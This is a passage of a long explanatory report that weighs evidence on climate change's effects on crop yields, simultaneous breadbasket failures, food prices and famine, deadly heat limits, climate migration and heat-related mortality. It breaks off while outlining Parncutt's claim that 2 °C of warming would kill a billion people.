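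The next table shows yields in 2100 as a multiple of today's, under three assumptions about how much they would grow without climate damage.

| Growth in yields to 2100 | No climate loss | 11% loss | 24% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same yearly step as since 1961 (+80%) | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| Half that step (+40%) | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion, or 1.24 times today's. If yields keep growing at their historical pace, food per person rises even with the 24% loss. If they grow at half that pace, the 11% loss leaves only enough to keep food per person at today's level, and any extra crops for meat or biofuel would have to come from new farmland. A population of 12.6 billion would need 1.5 times today's harvest, which only the cells at the top left of the table reach. The table slightly overstates the future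 loss, because today's yields already include part of the effect of climate change.

The slow loss of food production looks manageable if the world keeps investing in farming, but dangerous if the world is poor and divided. Even then, it would take decades to develop, though a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation could make it much larger.

### What extra carbon dioxide does for crops

Plants use carbon dioxide to grow, so more of it in the air can make them grow faster. It can also make them lose less water. Wheat, rice and soya beans respond fairly strongly. Maize and sorghum already concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves, so they gain little except in droughts.

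How much this offsets the heat is one of the main disputes about future harvests. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture* pools 1,010 published estimates from 56 studies and finds that heat alone lowers yields of all four major crops almost everywhere. With carbon dioxide included, yields of some crops rise. In 2021 Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues ran a set of crop models that simulate plant growth day by day. In the simulations with very high emissions, maize yields fell by 24% by the end of the century, but wheat yields rose by 18%.

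Hultgren and colleagues find smaller gains. In their middle scenario, with the fertilising effect included, yields fall by 16% for soya beans, 8.3% for maize and 7.7% for wheat, but rise by 4.9% for rice, according to e-mc2.gr's *Climate crisis could hit yields of key crops even if farmers adapt*. Viglione reports a 22.4% soya bean loss for the same scenario, so carbon dioxide seems to offset a little over a quarter of it.

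Open-field trials, in which researchers blow carbon dioxide over growing crops, have generally shown smaller benefits than greenhouse experiments. Crops also need enough nitrogen and water to use the extra carbon dioxide, and many African fields lack both. Grain grown with more of the gas contains somewhat less protein, iron and zinc, so the same weight of grain can be less nutritious.

### Several bad harvests in one year

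Breadbasket failures, which are large harvest losses in major grain regions, are common. *Land–atmosphere feedbacks contribute to crop failure in global rainfed breadbaskets* counts the worst quarter of years between 1983 and 2015 in each of 75 regions as failures. It finds that losses averaged about 15% for wheat and 7% for rice, with some regions losing up to half. Most failures have little effect on the world's food supply, because another region has a good year and traders ship the surplus.

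That insurance fails if several breadbaskets have poor harvests at the same time, and production is concentrated enough to make this a serious worry. The United States, China, Brazil and Argentina grow 68% of the world's maize, and the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine supply 87% of maize exports.

The best-known estimate of the danger comes from Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018), in *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*. They fitted statistical models of how maize responds to heat, especially to days above 29 °C, and added 2 °C or 4 °C of warming to the weather of 1979 to 2008. Above a crop's best temperature, each extra degree reduces yields by more than the last, so a summer that is hotter than average by the same amount does more damage in a warmer climate. The chance that the four biggest exporters would all lose more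 than 10% of their maize in any given year rose from almost zero to 7% with 2 °C of warming and 86% with 4 °C.

Other writers often repeat these numbers loosely. Kemp and colleagues apply them to the top four producing regions, "accounting for 87% of maize production", but the 87% is a share of exports. Even Carbon Brief's *Climate change could heighten risk of global food production ‘shocks’*, which Tigchelaar wrote, measures the warming from pre-industrial times. The original paper measures it from a climate that was already about 0.6 °C warmer, so its two cases correspond to roughly 2.6 °C and 4.6 °C above pre-industrial levels.

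A bigger problem with calling the 86% a chance of a shock is that most of it reflects slow, permanent loss. Tigchelaar and colleagues compared each year's yield with the average for 1999 to 2008. With 4 °C of extra warming, average American maize production is 46% below that baseline, so even good years count as losses of more than 10%. The world would have decades of warning of this decline and would no longer rely on those fields as it does now.

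The 7% tells us more about sudden failures, although it contains some slow loss too. It comes from multiplying the separate chances for the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine:

0.69 × 0.39 × 0.50 × 0.52 ≈ 0.07

This calculation assumes that weather in the four countries is unrelated. El Niño and similar patterns disturb several regions at once, so the true chance could be higher or lower, depending on whether the four tend to have poor harvests in the same years. The yields also come from the most productive part of each country, and the calculation leaves out new crop varieties, changes in rainfall and the small benefit of carbon dioxide. The yearly chance of losses above 20% in all four exporters is 0.1% with 2 °C of extra warming and 46% with 4 °C.

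Newer work avoids part of the problem by comparing each year with the record up to that point. In *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026) looked for years in which the area of the world's maize land in drought exceeded the previous record by at least 5%. They ran each of six climate models many times to separate the trend from chance.

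The probability of at least one such year between 2026 and 2099 is 52% under a middle emissions scenario and 60% under a very high one. By 2055 it exceeds 28%, compared with about 3% if soils were not drying. Estimates from individual models range widely, from 32% to 80% for the middle scenario. But this risk depends little on the retired scenario, so it is harder to dismiss than the 86%.

Under middle emissions, about 73% of these droughts happen because several regions have a fairly bad year at once, without any one of them breaking its own record by a wide margin. The drying is strongest in Brazil, Europe and the United States, while Argentina, China and India change little. Li and colleagues therefore suggest building up farming and exports in those three countries as a buffer.

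Dry soil does not always ruin a crop, and Li and colleagues do not estimate how much maize would be lost. Irrigation could save some of it, and a heatwave in the same weeks could increase the losses. Observations only weakly support either side. Between 1961 and 2016, the yearly chance of adverse climate conditions in all the maize breadbaskets at once rose from 0.8% to 1.1%, according to the review *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*.

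### From a lost harvest to hunger

The rise in food prices in 2007 and 2008 shows how a modest shortage can turn into a crisis. Harvests had been poor in several exporting countries, notably Australia. American ethanol plants were buying more and more maize, and expensive oil was raising the cost of fertiliser and transport.

Grain stocks are the first defence against poor harvests. The world now stores nearly a third of a year's use, which in theory would cover the loss of a tenth of the harvest for about three years. But China holds roughly half of this grain and rarely exports any. In 2007, wheat stocks outside China were unusually low.

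Low stocks make prices jump, because people cut back on almost everything else before they cut back on bread. As a rough rule:

price rise ≈ shortfall ÷ response

How much a food shortfall raises prices depends on how far buying falls, and supply from food reserves rises, for each 1% increase in price. If this combined response is 0.2%, a 5% shortfall raises the price by about 25%. If the reserves are empty and the response drops to 0.1%, the same shortfall raises the price by 50%.

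Governments then make the shortage worse by protecting their own people. During the crisis Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine banned maize exports, while importing countries made foreign grain cheaper for their citizens and so bought more of it. Tigchelaar and colleagues cite an estimate that these policies caused about a ninth of the 83% rise in the world maize price.

The effect on rice was much larger. India and Vietnam restricted exports, the Philippines bought in a panic, and the price roughly tripled within months even though the world had just grown a record crop. The price began to fall when Japan offered to release rice from its stores. Each government had acted sensibly from its own point of view, which suggests the same thing would happen again.

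On average, about two thirds of a change in the world maize price reaches shoppers in other countries. An 83% rise in the world price would therefore raise local prices by roughly 50%. A household that spent half its income on maize would then need three quarters of its income to buy the same amount, so it would sell a goat, take a child out of school or skip meals. A European household would barely notice, because grain is a small part of the price of a loaf.

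Counting the people harmed was difficult. UN officials announced in 2009 that more than a billion people were hungry, but their statisticians later changed the method and concluded that the rise in hunger had been much smaller. Some poor farmers had gained from selling at higher prices, and several large countries, including India and China, had kept their own prices stable. Export bans hurt importers but protected people in the countries that imposed them. Higher prices also led to unrest in dozens of countries, and a much larger shortage might do more lasting political damage.

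### The shocks of 2026

Three shocks hit the food system in 2026. A very strong El Niño disturbed rainfall across the tropics. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, cut supplies of nitrogen fertiliser and of the natural gas that factories use to make it. War disrupted grain shipments from Russian and Ukrainian ports on the Black Sea.

The world still grew enough grain. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated on 4 December that the 2026 cereal harvest would reach 3,000 million tonnes. That is 1.7% less than the year before but slightly more than the 2,974 million tonnes that people, animals and factories are expected to use. The forecast has risen since late May, when it was 2,982 million tonnes, as reported in MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026). The FAO's index of world food prices averaged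 132.0 points in November, 5.4% higher than a year earlier but 17.6% below its March 2022 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026).

These figures support the view that climate change will cause only gradual disruption, since three shocks together produced neither a collapse in supply nor a price crisis like that of 2008. However, there are reasons not to rely on them too heavily.

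World cereal stocks include grain that importers can't get. In its November outlook, the FAO expected stocks to rise by 1.8%, but largely because Russia and Ukraine could not ship their wheat. Ukraine's wheat stocks will more than double to 13.1 million tonnes, and Russia's will be the largest since at least 2001, according to *Global Wheat Stocks Head for a Record* (Good, 2026). Importers escaped the worst partly by luck, because North Africa had good harvests and needed less foreign wheat.

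Rice supplies are also tighter than those of wheat or maize. The FAO expects world rice production to fall for the first time in four seasons, because of El Niño and poor profits for farmers, and rice prices rose by 4.8% in November. Reserves from earlier years are the second highest on record and should cover the gap for now.

The fertiliser shortage may have its main effect in 2027, because fertiliser was least affordable between April and June, after many northern farmers had bought what they needed for the year. High costs are now discouraging planting in several countries, and South Africa's farmers may plant about 10% less maize. In a longer disruption, farmers might have to cut all their inputs, such as fertiliser. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* estimates that a cut of a quarter would lower world wheat production by 15%, and a cut of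 half would lower maize production by more than 25%. Losing fertiliser and machinery could therefore do as much harm in one season as Hultgren and colleagues expect from decades of warming, and a hot, dry year might add to the losses.

Events in 2026 show that the food system can absorb several moderate shocks when stocks are high and most large exporters have decent crops. No breadbasket failed badly enough that year to test whether the system could also withstand the case that worries Li and colleagues.

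### Why famines happen

Ritchie (2026), a data scientist who writes about food, argues that hunger "is not a problem of global food shortage". The history of modern famine largely supports this. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal had more food in 1943, when famine struck, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice faster than labourers' wages. Some historians reply that the official figures missed losses from a crop disease, but few doubt that British policy made the famine far deadlier. In China after 1958, the government took grain from starving villages and exported some of it. The recent famines in Sudan and Gaza happened in war zones while world harvests were near record highs.

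People in these places starved because someone took their food, blocked it or left them unable to pay for it. So a fall of 5% or 10% in the world's harvest need not cause famine anywhere, and a ceasefire or a cash payment can save people whom a better harvest elsewhere would not help. This is a strong objection to any argument that lower yields lead directly to mass starvation.

The recent evidence is less reassuring about a sudden global shock, because it all comes from decades when the world had grain to spare. The world has not lost a tenth of its cereal harvest in any year since global records began in 1961, so nobody knows how well trade and aid would work if it did. Politics can also make a drought deadlier. In Somalia in 2011, a failed harvest, high world prices and an armed group that kept out aid all contributed to the famine, and many people would probably have survived if any one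 of these had been absent.

An older case comes closer to a multiple breadbasket failure. From 1876 to 1878, a very strong El Niño brought drought to India, northern China and Brazil at the same time, and tens of millions of people died. Merchants in British India exported grain throughout, and officials kept relief to a minimum because they thought generosity would encourage idleness. Without the drought there would have been no famine, but these policies made the famine worse, so drought alone does not explain the deaths.

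Governments today have railways, weather forecasts, food aid and far larger harvests. Livestock eat more than a third of the world's cereals each year, so even a 20% loss, about 600 million tonnes, would be less than the amount fed to animals. To share that grain, countries would have to slaughter herds and keep exporting while their own voters faced rising prices. In 2008, when the shortage was much smaller, several of the main exporters closed their borders to grain exports.

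## Deadly heat and mass migration

Extreme heat could drive people out of a region even if it had plenty of food. In one common version of the worst-case view, heat makes much of the tropics uninhabitable, hundreds of millions of people flee to cooler countries, and the strain causes political breakdown there. Any of these claims could be wrong, including the first.

### The old survival limit

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and will die if that heat can't escape. When the air is hotter than the skin, the body can lose heat only by sweating, which cools the skin as the sweat evaporates. Humid air slows the evaporation.

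The *wet-bulb temperature* combines heat and humidity in one number. It is the reading of a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth, with air blowing past it. Evaporation cools the cloth far below the air temperature in dry air, but not at all at 100% humidity. A wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C corresponds to air at 35 °C with 100% humidity, or at 46 °C with 50% humidity, according to Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought*.

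In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed that nobody could survive six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. The body's core is at about 37 °C and can shed heat only if the skin stays at 35 °C or less. Above the limit, even a naked, soaking wet person in front of a fan can't keep their skin that cool. Being fit or used to heat can't raise the limit, because it is set by physics.

Twenty-one weather stations have already recorded a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, at least briefly. In Sherwood and Huber's simulations, the world had to warm by 5 to 7 °C before such heat occurred every year, according to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (Powis, Byrne and colleagues, 2023).

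### Lower limits from experiments

The 35 °C limit assumes that people can sweat as much as they need to. In 2022 researchers at Penn State tested this on 24 healthy people aged 18 to 34, raising the heat or humidity in a chamber while they did light exercise. Brown (2026), in *Phoenix's July 2023 heat wave never came close*, reports that the participants' core temperatures began to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31 °C in humid air and 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air. Sweat evaporates easily in dry air, but the body can produce only a limited amount.

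Physiologists call heat stress *uncompensable* when the body can no longer keep its temperature from rising. Death comes later if the heat lasts. In an experiment at the University of Ottawa, a dozen volunteers spent up to nine hours in a chamber at 42 °C. According to Grist, the results confirmed a wet-bulb limit of 26 to 31 °C. Most volunteers completed the nine hours, and the researchers estimated that heatstroke would have followed after about ten.

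Older people sweat less, and sunshine adds heat that a wet-bulb reading leaves out. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023), by Jennifer Vanos and colleagues, models the effects of both on the body. The estimated wet-bulb limits for survival range from about 26 to 34 °C for young adults and from about 22 to 34 °C for older ones, and are lowest in dry heat.

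In 2026, Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied this model to six past heatwaves. They looked for six-hour periods in which a resting person's core temperature would reach 43 °C, which is usually fatal. All six heatwaves contained such periods for people over 65 in full sun, though none came near a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. Peak wet-bulb temperatures ranged from 24.3 °C in Phoenix to 30.9 °C in Larkana, Pakistan, according to the University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026). Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) reports that one period in Larkana would have killed even young adults in full sun, and that some periods in both cities would have killed older people in the shade.

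### How often heat will pass the limits

In *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (2023), Vecellio, Kong and colleagues used the Penn State limits to calculate where people will face uncompensable heat. The table gives the hours per year (out of 8,760) above the limit in eight cities.

| City | 2 °C of warming | 3 °C | 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hudaydah, Yemen | 340 | 1,276 | 2,407 |
| Lahore, Pakistan | 147 | 447 | 1,014 |
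| Dubai, United Arab Emirates | 118 | 384 | 784 |
| Delhi, India | 39 | 171 | 557 |
| Shanghai, China | 19 | 101 | 328 |
| Dhaka, Bangladesh | 17 | 85 | 346 |
| Lagos, Nigeria | 1 | 12 | 109 |
| Chicago, United States | 1 | 6 | 32 |

The climate simulations behind these figures used the retired SSP5-8.5 scenario, but this matters little because Vecellio and colleagues report results by level of warming, not by date. At 4 °C of warming, about 2.7 billion people would face the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days above the limit each year, and 364 million would face three months of them. With the old 35 °C limit, total exposure at that level of warming would be almost 200 times smaller.

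Exposure roughly quadruples between 2 and 3 °C of warming. Most of it is in South Asia, eastern China, the Persian Gulf and sub-Saharan Africa, but rare events spread much further. Powis and colleagues estimated the share of European weather stations that would have six hours of uncompensable heat at least once a century. It rises from 2.9% with 1 °C of warming to 24.5% with 2 °C.

The limits in the table are for healthy young adults in the shade. In August 2026 Qinqin Kong, Eran Bendavid and colleagues published estimates with a separate limit for each age group. Each degree of warming exposes about a billion more people to at least 180 hours of uncompensable heat a year, according to Stanford University's *Study maps extreme heat risks for older adults* (2026). At 3 °C, 1.5 billion of the people exposed would be in India, China, Pakistan and Bangladesh, nearly three quarters of the world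 total. Older people face more of this heat at 1.5 °C of warming than young adults do at 4 °C, so population ageing matters at least as much as warming.

### Cities above the limit

The Phoenix heatwave had the most dangerous conditions of the six. Brown reports that 24% of all six-hour periods there in July 2023 would have been deadly for an older person who stayed in the sun. Yet Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and has about 4.5 million people, recorded 645 heat-related deaths in all of 2023. That is a terrible toll for a rich county, but the city kept functioning because almost everyone could get to an air-conditioned room.

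Jacobabad, a much poorer city in Pakistan, reached wet-bulb temperatures as high as 33 °C on several days in 2022. Vecellio and colleagues cite only 90 reported deaths immediately after that heatwave, and think that people used to humid heat may tolerate more of it than the volunteers in Pennsylvania did. Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspect that hot, crowded, poor countries fail to record most of their heat deaths, and both explanations could be true.

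Records of past heatwaves also suggest that wet-bulb temperature is a poor predictor of heat deaths. *Reclassifying lethal heat* (Rouse, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) examined 125,411 heatwaves in 140 cities, including 979 with documented deaths. None of the lethal heatwaves exceeded a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, and more than half stayed below 25 °C. Fewer than 4% of the heatwaves above 30 °C were recorded as lethal. Temperatures far above what a population was used to, together with its age and health, predicted deaths much better. The comparison probably makes very humid heat look safer than it is, because a heatwave counts as lethal only if someone published evidence of the deaths. Rouse and colleagues acknowledge that the Indian records are incomplete.

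These findings weaken the idea that a city suddenly becomes uninhabitable at a certain temperature. They also mean that heat can kill many people in places that never approach a physical limit.

### The human climate niche

Another approach ignores physiology and asks where people have actually lived. In *Future of the human climate niche* (2020), Chi Xu and colleagues found that for thousands of years most people had lived within a fairly narrow range of average temperatures. Lenton, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the human cost of global warming*, refined the calculation, which works as follows:

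1. Sort the world's people in 1980 by the average temperature, over the whole year, of the place where they lived. The resulting curve has a large peak at about 12 °C and a smaller one at about 27 °C, mostly in South Asia. This curve is the niche.
2. Take a future climate and work out how people would have to spread across the map to keep the same curve.
3. Compare that ideal map with where people are likely to live. The share of people who don't fit is the share "outside the niche".

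In simplified terms, if a district of a million people warms to a temperature where the curve is half as high, the method counts about half a million of them as outside the niche. "Outside the niche" is easy to misread, because the calculation doesn't show that those people can't live there. By this measure, warming had already put more than 600 million people outside the niche by about 2010.

A simpler measure is the number of people living where the average temperature is 29 °C or more, as it now is on only 0.8% of the Earth's land. Kemp and colleagues project that about 2 billion people could live in such heat by 2070, compared with 30 million now. This figure, the best known from the niche research, assumes SSP3's rapid population growth and SSP3-7.0 emissions, which are higher than in any of the new scenarios.

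A milder scenario mostly delays this result. With middle emissions and a population that peaks at 9.5 billion, Lenton and colleagues still find 2.1 billion people living in average annual temperatures above 29 °C in about 2090, when warming reaches 2.7 °C. Part of the increase comes from population growth in hot countries. The study's figures imply that the same warming would expose roughly 1.2 billion people to such heat if the population had stayed at its 2010 size and distribution. Limiting warming to 1.5 °C would reduce the 2.1 billion to about 0.4 billion.

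### Does the niche set a limit?

People settled where they did for many reasons besides temperature. Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research quantifying the impact of increased average temperature* that both peaks of the curve contain large river deltas, which have always attracted settlers. Wealth and history matter too. Singapore averages about 28 °C and is one of the richest places in the world. Khartoum and Niamey, the capitals of Sudan and Niger, average 29 °C or more and have each grown to over a million people.

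Lenton and colleagues reply that crops and livestock have a similar niche, and that the human niche has changed little in 6,000 years despite new technology. They conclude that technology has limited power to widen it. Their point about crops is a good one because about 2 billion people live by subsistence farming. The long record is weaker evidence about technology, because air conditioning became common only in the past few decades. Large numbers of people have since moved to hot places. The United Arab Emirates had about 300,000 residents in 1970 and now has more than 10 million, most of them immigrants.

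Working hours can also change. Several Gulf states ban outdoor work around midday in summer, and farmers in hot countries often start before dawn. But Christian Franzke, a climate physicist, told the Science Media Centre that a midday break probably wouldn't preserve all the work people do now. Night shifts also depend on cool nights. According to Stanford University, older people could face intolerable heat day and night for several months in a row with less than 3 °C of warming.

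Air conditioning is the most effective protection against extreme heat, but the people most at risk don't have it. Only about one in ten Indian households owns a unit. Many poor families rely on evaporative coolers, which blow air over wet pads and stop working when the air is humid. People who lay bricks or harvest rice also have to work outdoors, where air conditioning can't protect them.

Cities that depend on cooling are vulnerable to power failures during heatwaves. In 2023 Brian Stone and colleagues simulated a blackout of several days during a heatwave in Phoenix and estimated that about 13,000 people would die, close to 1% of the city's population. Heat makes blackouts more likely because it raises demand for power while straining power lines and transformers. Such a disaster would be one of the worst in American history, but it would not destroy the city.

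In rich places, extreme heat looks like a growing expense and an occasional catastrophe. In poor places, it could make ordinary outdoor life impossible for weeks at a time, well before the heat became impossible to survive. Many people there would then have good reason to leave.

### Counting future migrants

*Groundswell*, a pair of World Bank reports from 2018 and 2021, projects climate migration globally. The second report estimated that up to 216 million people might move within their own countries by 2050, including 86 million in sub-Saharan Africa, 49 million in East Asia and the Pacific, and 40 million in South Asia (World Bank, *Millions on the move in their own countries*, 2021).

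The researchers used a gravity model, which divides a country into small squares and assumes that each square attracts people according to its population, distance and advantages. They ran the model once without climate change and once with the expected changes in water, harvests and sea level, then counted the difference between the two population maps as climate migrants.

The headline number is the top of a range from 48 million to 216 million, according to State of the Planet (2021), the news site of Columbia University's climate school. The upper figure assumes unequal development and the emissions of RCP8.5, though emissions scenarios have less time to diverge by 2050 than by 2100. Those 216 million people would be about 3% of the projected population of the regions covered.

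*Groundswell* excludes high-income countries and anyone who crosses a border, as Devex's *Climate change could internally displace 216M people, World Bank warns* notes, and it models slow changes instead of sudden disasters. The true total could therefore be higher.

Claims that climate change could create a billion refugees rest on much cruder methods. In 2007 the charity Christian Aid warned that a billion people could be forced from their homes by 2050, but it attributed about 645 million of those displacements to dams, mines and other development projects and 250 million to climate change. In 2020 the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, said that 1.2 billion people could be displaced by 2050. It had added up the entire populations of 31 countries that it judged too fragile to withstand food and water shortages, disasters and population growth. It had not estimated how many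 of those people would move.

Having 2 billion people outside the human climate niche does not necessarily mean there will be 2 billion migrants. Lisa Schipper, a geographer at the University of Bonn, warned through the Science Media Centre against reading the results of niche studies as a forecast of mass exodus. Such forecasts can be wrong. In the mid-2000s, UN bodies repeated a prediction of 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, based on work by the ecologist Norman Myers. When 2010 came, populations were growing in several of the places people had been expected to leave.

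### Who moves, and how far

Most people stay where they are even when conditions become much worse, according to the studies reviewed in *Trapped by climate change?* (Freihardt 2025), a paper on Bangladeshis whose riverbanks are eroding. Those who leave usually go a short distance. Klein adds that the large majority of people displaced by climate have stayed in their own country or gone to a neighbouring one.

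Many people displaced by disasters return home. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, which tracks people displaced within their own countries, counted 45.8 million displacements by disasters in 2024, the most on record. About 11 million of them were in the United States, mostly evacuations from hurricanes. At the end of the year, 9.8 million people worldwide were still displaced by disasters.

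Heat may be more likely than floods to make people leave permanently. In Pakistan, Valerie Mueller and colleagues found in 2014 that hot years led more men to leave their villages for good, mainly because farm incomes fell, while floods had little effect. Kong and Bendavid expect uncompensable heat to drive migration both within countries and across borders, but their study measures exposure to heat, not migration.

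Moving costs money, and climate damage can leave people too poor to move. Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri (2016) compared 115 countries over four decades and found that rising temperatures increased emigration from middle-income countries but reduced it from the poorest ones. *Prioritizing involuntary immobility in climate policy and disaster planning* (2025) argues that climate change is unlikely to cause mass migration. It describes large numbers of people who cannot leave dangerous places because of poverty, war or the law, many of them in informal settlements, refugee camps and prisons. Governments largely overlook them, partly because people who stay are hard to count.

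Researchers call these people "trapped populations", a term that spread after a British government report, *Foresight*, drew attention to them in 2011. Sengupta (2025), in *Environmental immobility*, reviews the research that followed. But not everyone who stays is trapped. In interviews from rural and coastal Bangladesh, *Climate change and non-migration* (2022) found that fewer than a third of participants wanted to leave but couldn't. Besides lack of money, their obstacles included poor health, family duties and bad government. The sample was not designed to represent the country, so the fraction is only suggestive.

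This evidence seriously weakens the second step of the argument, that people will flee across borders when their homes become uninhabitable. But it doesn't suggest that they will be much safer. If the poorest can't leave, they will face extreme heat at home without cooling, and more of the harm will be deaths rather than migration. The evidence also comes from a world about 1 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and nobody has observed what people do when a whole region has uncompensable heat for months each year.

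### What happens to the countries that receive them

Mass migration need not lead to political breakdown, which is the last step in the argument. If one in ten of *Groundswell*'s 216 million migrants also crossed a border, that would be about 22 million people over thirty years, compared with the 304 million who already live outside the country of their birth. Migration within a country can be far larger without bringing down the state. China has almost 300 million rural migrant workers, and their move to the cities helped make it rich.

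Speed and politics seem to matter more than the total number of migrants. In 2015 just over a million people reached Europe by sea, about 0.2% of the European Union's population, and the resulting dispute strengthened nationalist parties across the continent. In 2022 more than four million Ukrainians arrived, and the reaction was much calmer. Part of the difference is explained by sympathy for the victims of a Russian invasion, most of whom were women and children from a neighbouring country. But EU governments also gave them an immediate right to live and work there, which spared them years in camps and asylum queues.

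Poorer neighbours usually carry a much heavier burden. At the peak, Syrian refugees made up about a fifth of Lebanon's residents, though Lebanon's own banks and politicians were mostly to blame for its economic collapse in 2019. Larger numbers arriving faster could do more damage in a fragile country, especially one hit by the same heat or drought. Kemp and colleagues point out that today's fragile states overlap strikingly with the places that may average more than 29 °C by 2070.

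Migration is also one of the oldest ways of coping with a bad climate. A daughter who works in a city can send money home for a pump, a concrete house or next year's seed, and a family with incomes in two places is less likely to lose both in one drought. Migration helps less when people move from one danger to another. *A Risk Exchange* (2021) describes migrants in Bangladesh as "trapped at destination", in places as exposed to climate hazards as the homes they had left.

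Much of the outcome depends on the countries that receive migrants. Franzke wants them to create legal routes now and to plan the housing and services newcomers will need. If they close their borders instead, some people will stay in lethal heat, others will pay smugglers, and the arrivals will look more like the crisis voters feared.

Australia has tried the first approach on a very small scale. Under a treaty with Tuvalu, a country of low Pacific islands with about 10,000 people, it offers up to 280 Tuvaluans a year the right to live and work there. When the first ballot opened in 2025, more than 80% of the population entered. The visa lets people come and go freely, so many may only have wanted the option of moving, but the response suggests that closed borders are one reason so few people have left places like Tuvalu. No country has made a similar offer to Bangladesh, which has roughly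 175 million people.

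## Population decline, through deaths and through fewer births

"Population decline" can mean that climate change kills people or that people have fewer children, and arguments about climate change often switch between the two. The United Nations expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). If the world's population fell by the same proportion, 55%, the loss would be more than twice the 25% in Kemp and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe. But most of the deaths behind China's decline will be from old age, and too few children will be born to replace those who die.

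### Deaths that researchers can estimate from records

Death certificates don't list climate change as a cause, so researchers use recorded deaths and temperatures to estimate how many deaths heat caused. They then use climate models to estimate how much of that heat was due to human activity. In 2021 Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues did this for 732 places in 43 countries and attributed 37% of the heat deaths between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused warming.

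*Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* (Spratt, 2026) cites an estimate from the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. That is 63% more than in the 1990s, partly because there are now more people, and more old people. If the 37% share of heat deaths attributed to human-caused warming holds worldwide, that warming already kills about 200,000 people a year through heat.

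In the best-known forecast, published in 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) expected climate change to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. For 2030, it forecast 95,000 additional deaths from childhood undernutrition, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat among older people. The WHO modelled each cause separately, comparing a future with climate change to one with the same economic growth and no further warming. It left out river floods, water shortages, economic damage and war.

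In 2019 the health researchers Andrew Haines and Kristie Ebi called the WHO figure conservative because of these gaps. Its estimate of heat deaths also looks too low next to the 200,000 above, although the WHO counted only people over 65, assumed some adaptation and measured warming from a later starting point. Even four times the WHO figure would be 20 million deaths over the two decades, or about 0.2% of the world's people.

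### Subtracting the cold

Cold also causes deaths, and warming reduces them. Qi Zhao and colleagues (2021) estimated that between 2000 and 2019 cold contributed to about 4.6 million deaths a year and heat to about 0.5 million. Over those two decades the share of deaths due to cold fell by more than the share due to heat rose, so the combined share fell slightly. Some people who expect only gradual disruption conclude that warming will continue to save lives.

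Warming will probably end up causing more deaths from heat than it prevents from cold. Most cold deaths happen on moderately chilly days, when a degree of warming removes only some of the danger, whereas deaths rise steeply at the hottest temperatures. In 2022 Tamma Carleton and colleagues used death records from 40 countries to estimate the effect on both, allowing for rising incomes and adaptation to heat. Under the very high emissions of RCP8.5, climate change would cause a net 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, or about 7 million a year in a world of 10 billion. Deaths would fall in cold, rich places and rise sharply in hot, poor ones. Under a middle scenario, the harm would be less than a quarter as large.

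Bressler, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Estimates of Country Level Temperature-Related Mortality Damage*, reached a similar result from different data. Assuming incomes rise, they expected the world's death rate at the end of the century to be 4.2% higher under RCP8.5 and 1.1% higher under RCP4.5. Pierre Masselot and colleagues (2025) projected a net 2.3 million additional deaths by 2099 in 854 European cities under the high emissions of SSP3-7.0 and without adaptation, even though one might expect milder winters to help most in Europe.

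### The mortality cost of carbon

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, turned results like these into a running total. Bressler added deaths to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate:

extra deaths in a year = population × normal death rate × δ(T)

Here δ(T) is the proportional rise in the death rate at T degrees of warming. Bressler fitted this curve to three earlier studies, including the WHO's and an early version of Carleton and colleagues' work, so these estimates are not independent of one another.

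The model projects that extra deaths will rise slowly at first, with about 100,000 a year below 2 °C of warming but more than 4 million a year at 4 °C. Between 2020 and 2100, it projects a total of 83 million extra deaths if warming reaches 4.1 °C by 2100, and 9 million if it reaches 2.4 °C. The range of estimates is wide, and at its lower end extra carbon dioxide saves lives because fewer people die of cold. Like the studies it draws on, the model leaves out war, flooding and most of the effects of failed harvests.

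Bressler also calculated that, on the path to 4.1 °C, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide added in 2020 cause one death by 2100. That is the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average Americans or 146 Nigerians. Newspapers reported this rate widely, but it is easy to misuse because it applies only to small additions to total emissions. Carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 is still warming the air in the 2090s, when each further rise in temperature causes more deaths, so an extra million tonnes in 2020 causes about 5 deaths in the late 2040s but 40 in the late 2090s.

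### The claim of a billion deaths

The claim that 2 °C of warming will kill a billion people comes from Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*. Parncutt, a music psychologist at the University of Graz, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Burning a trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by about 2 °C.
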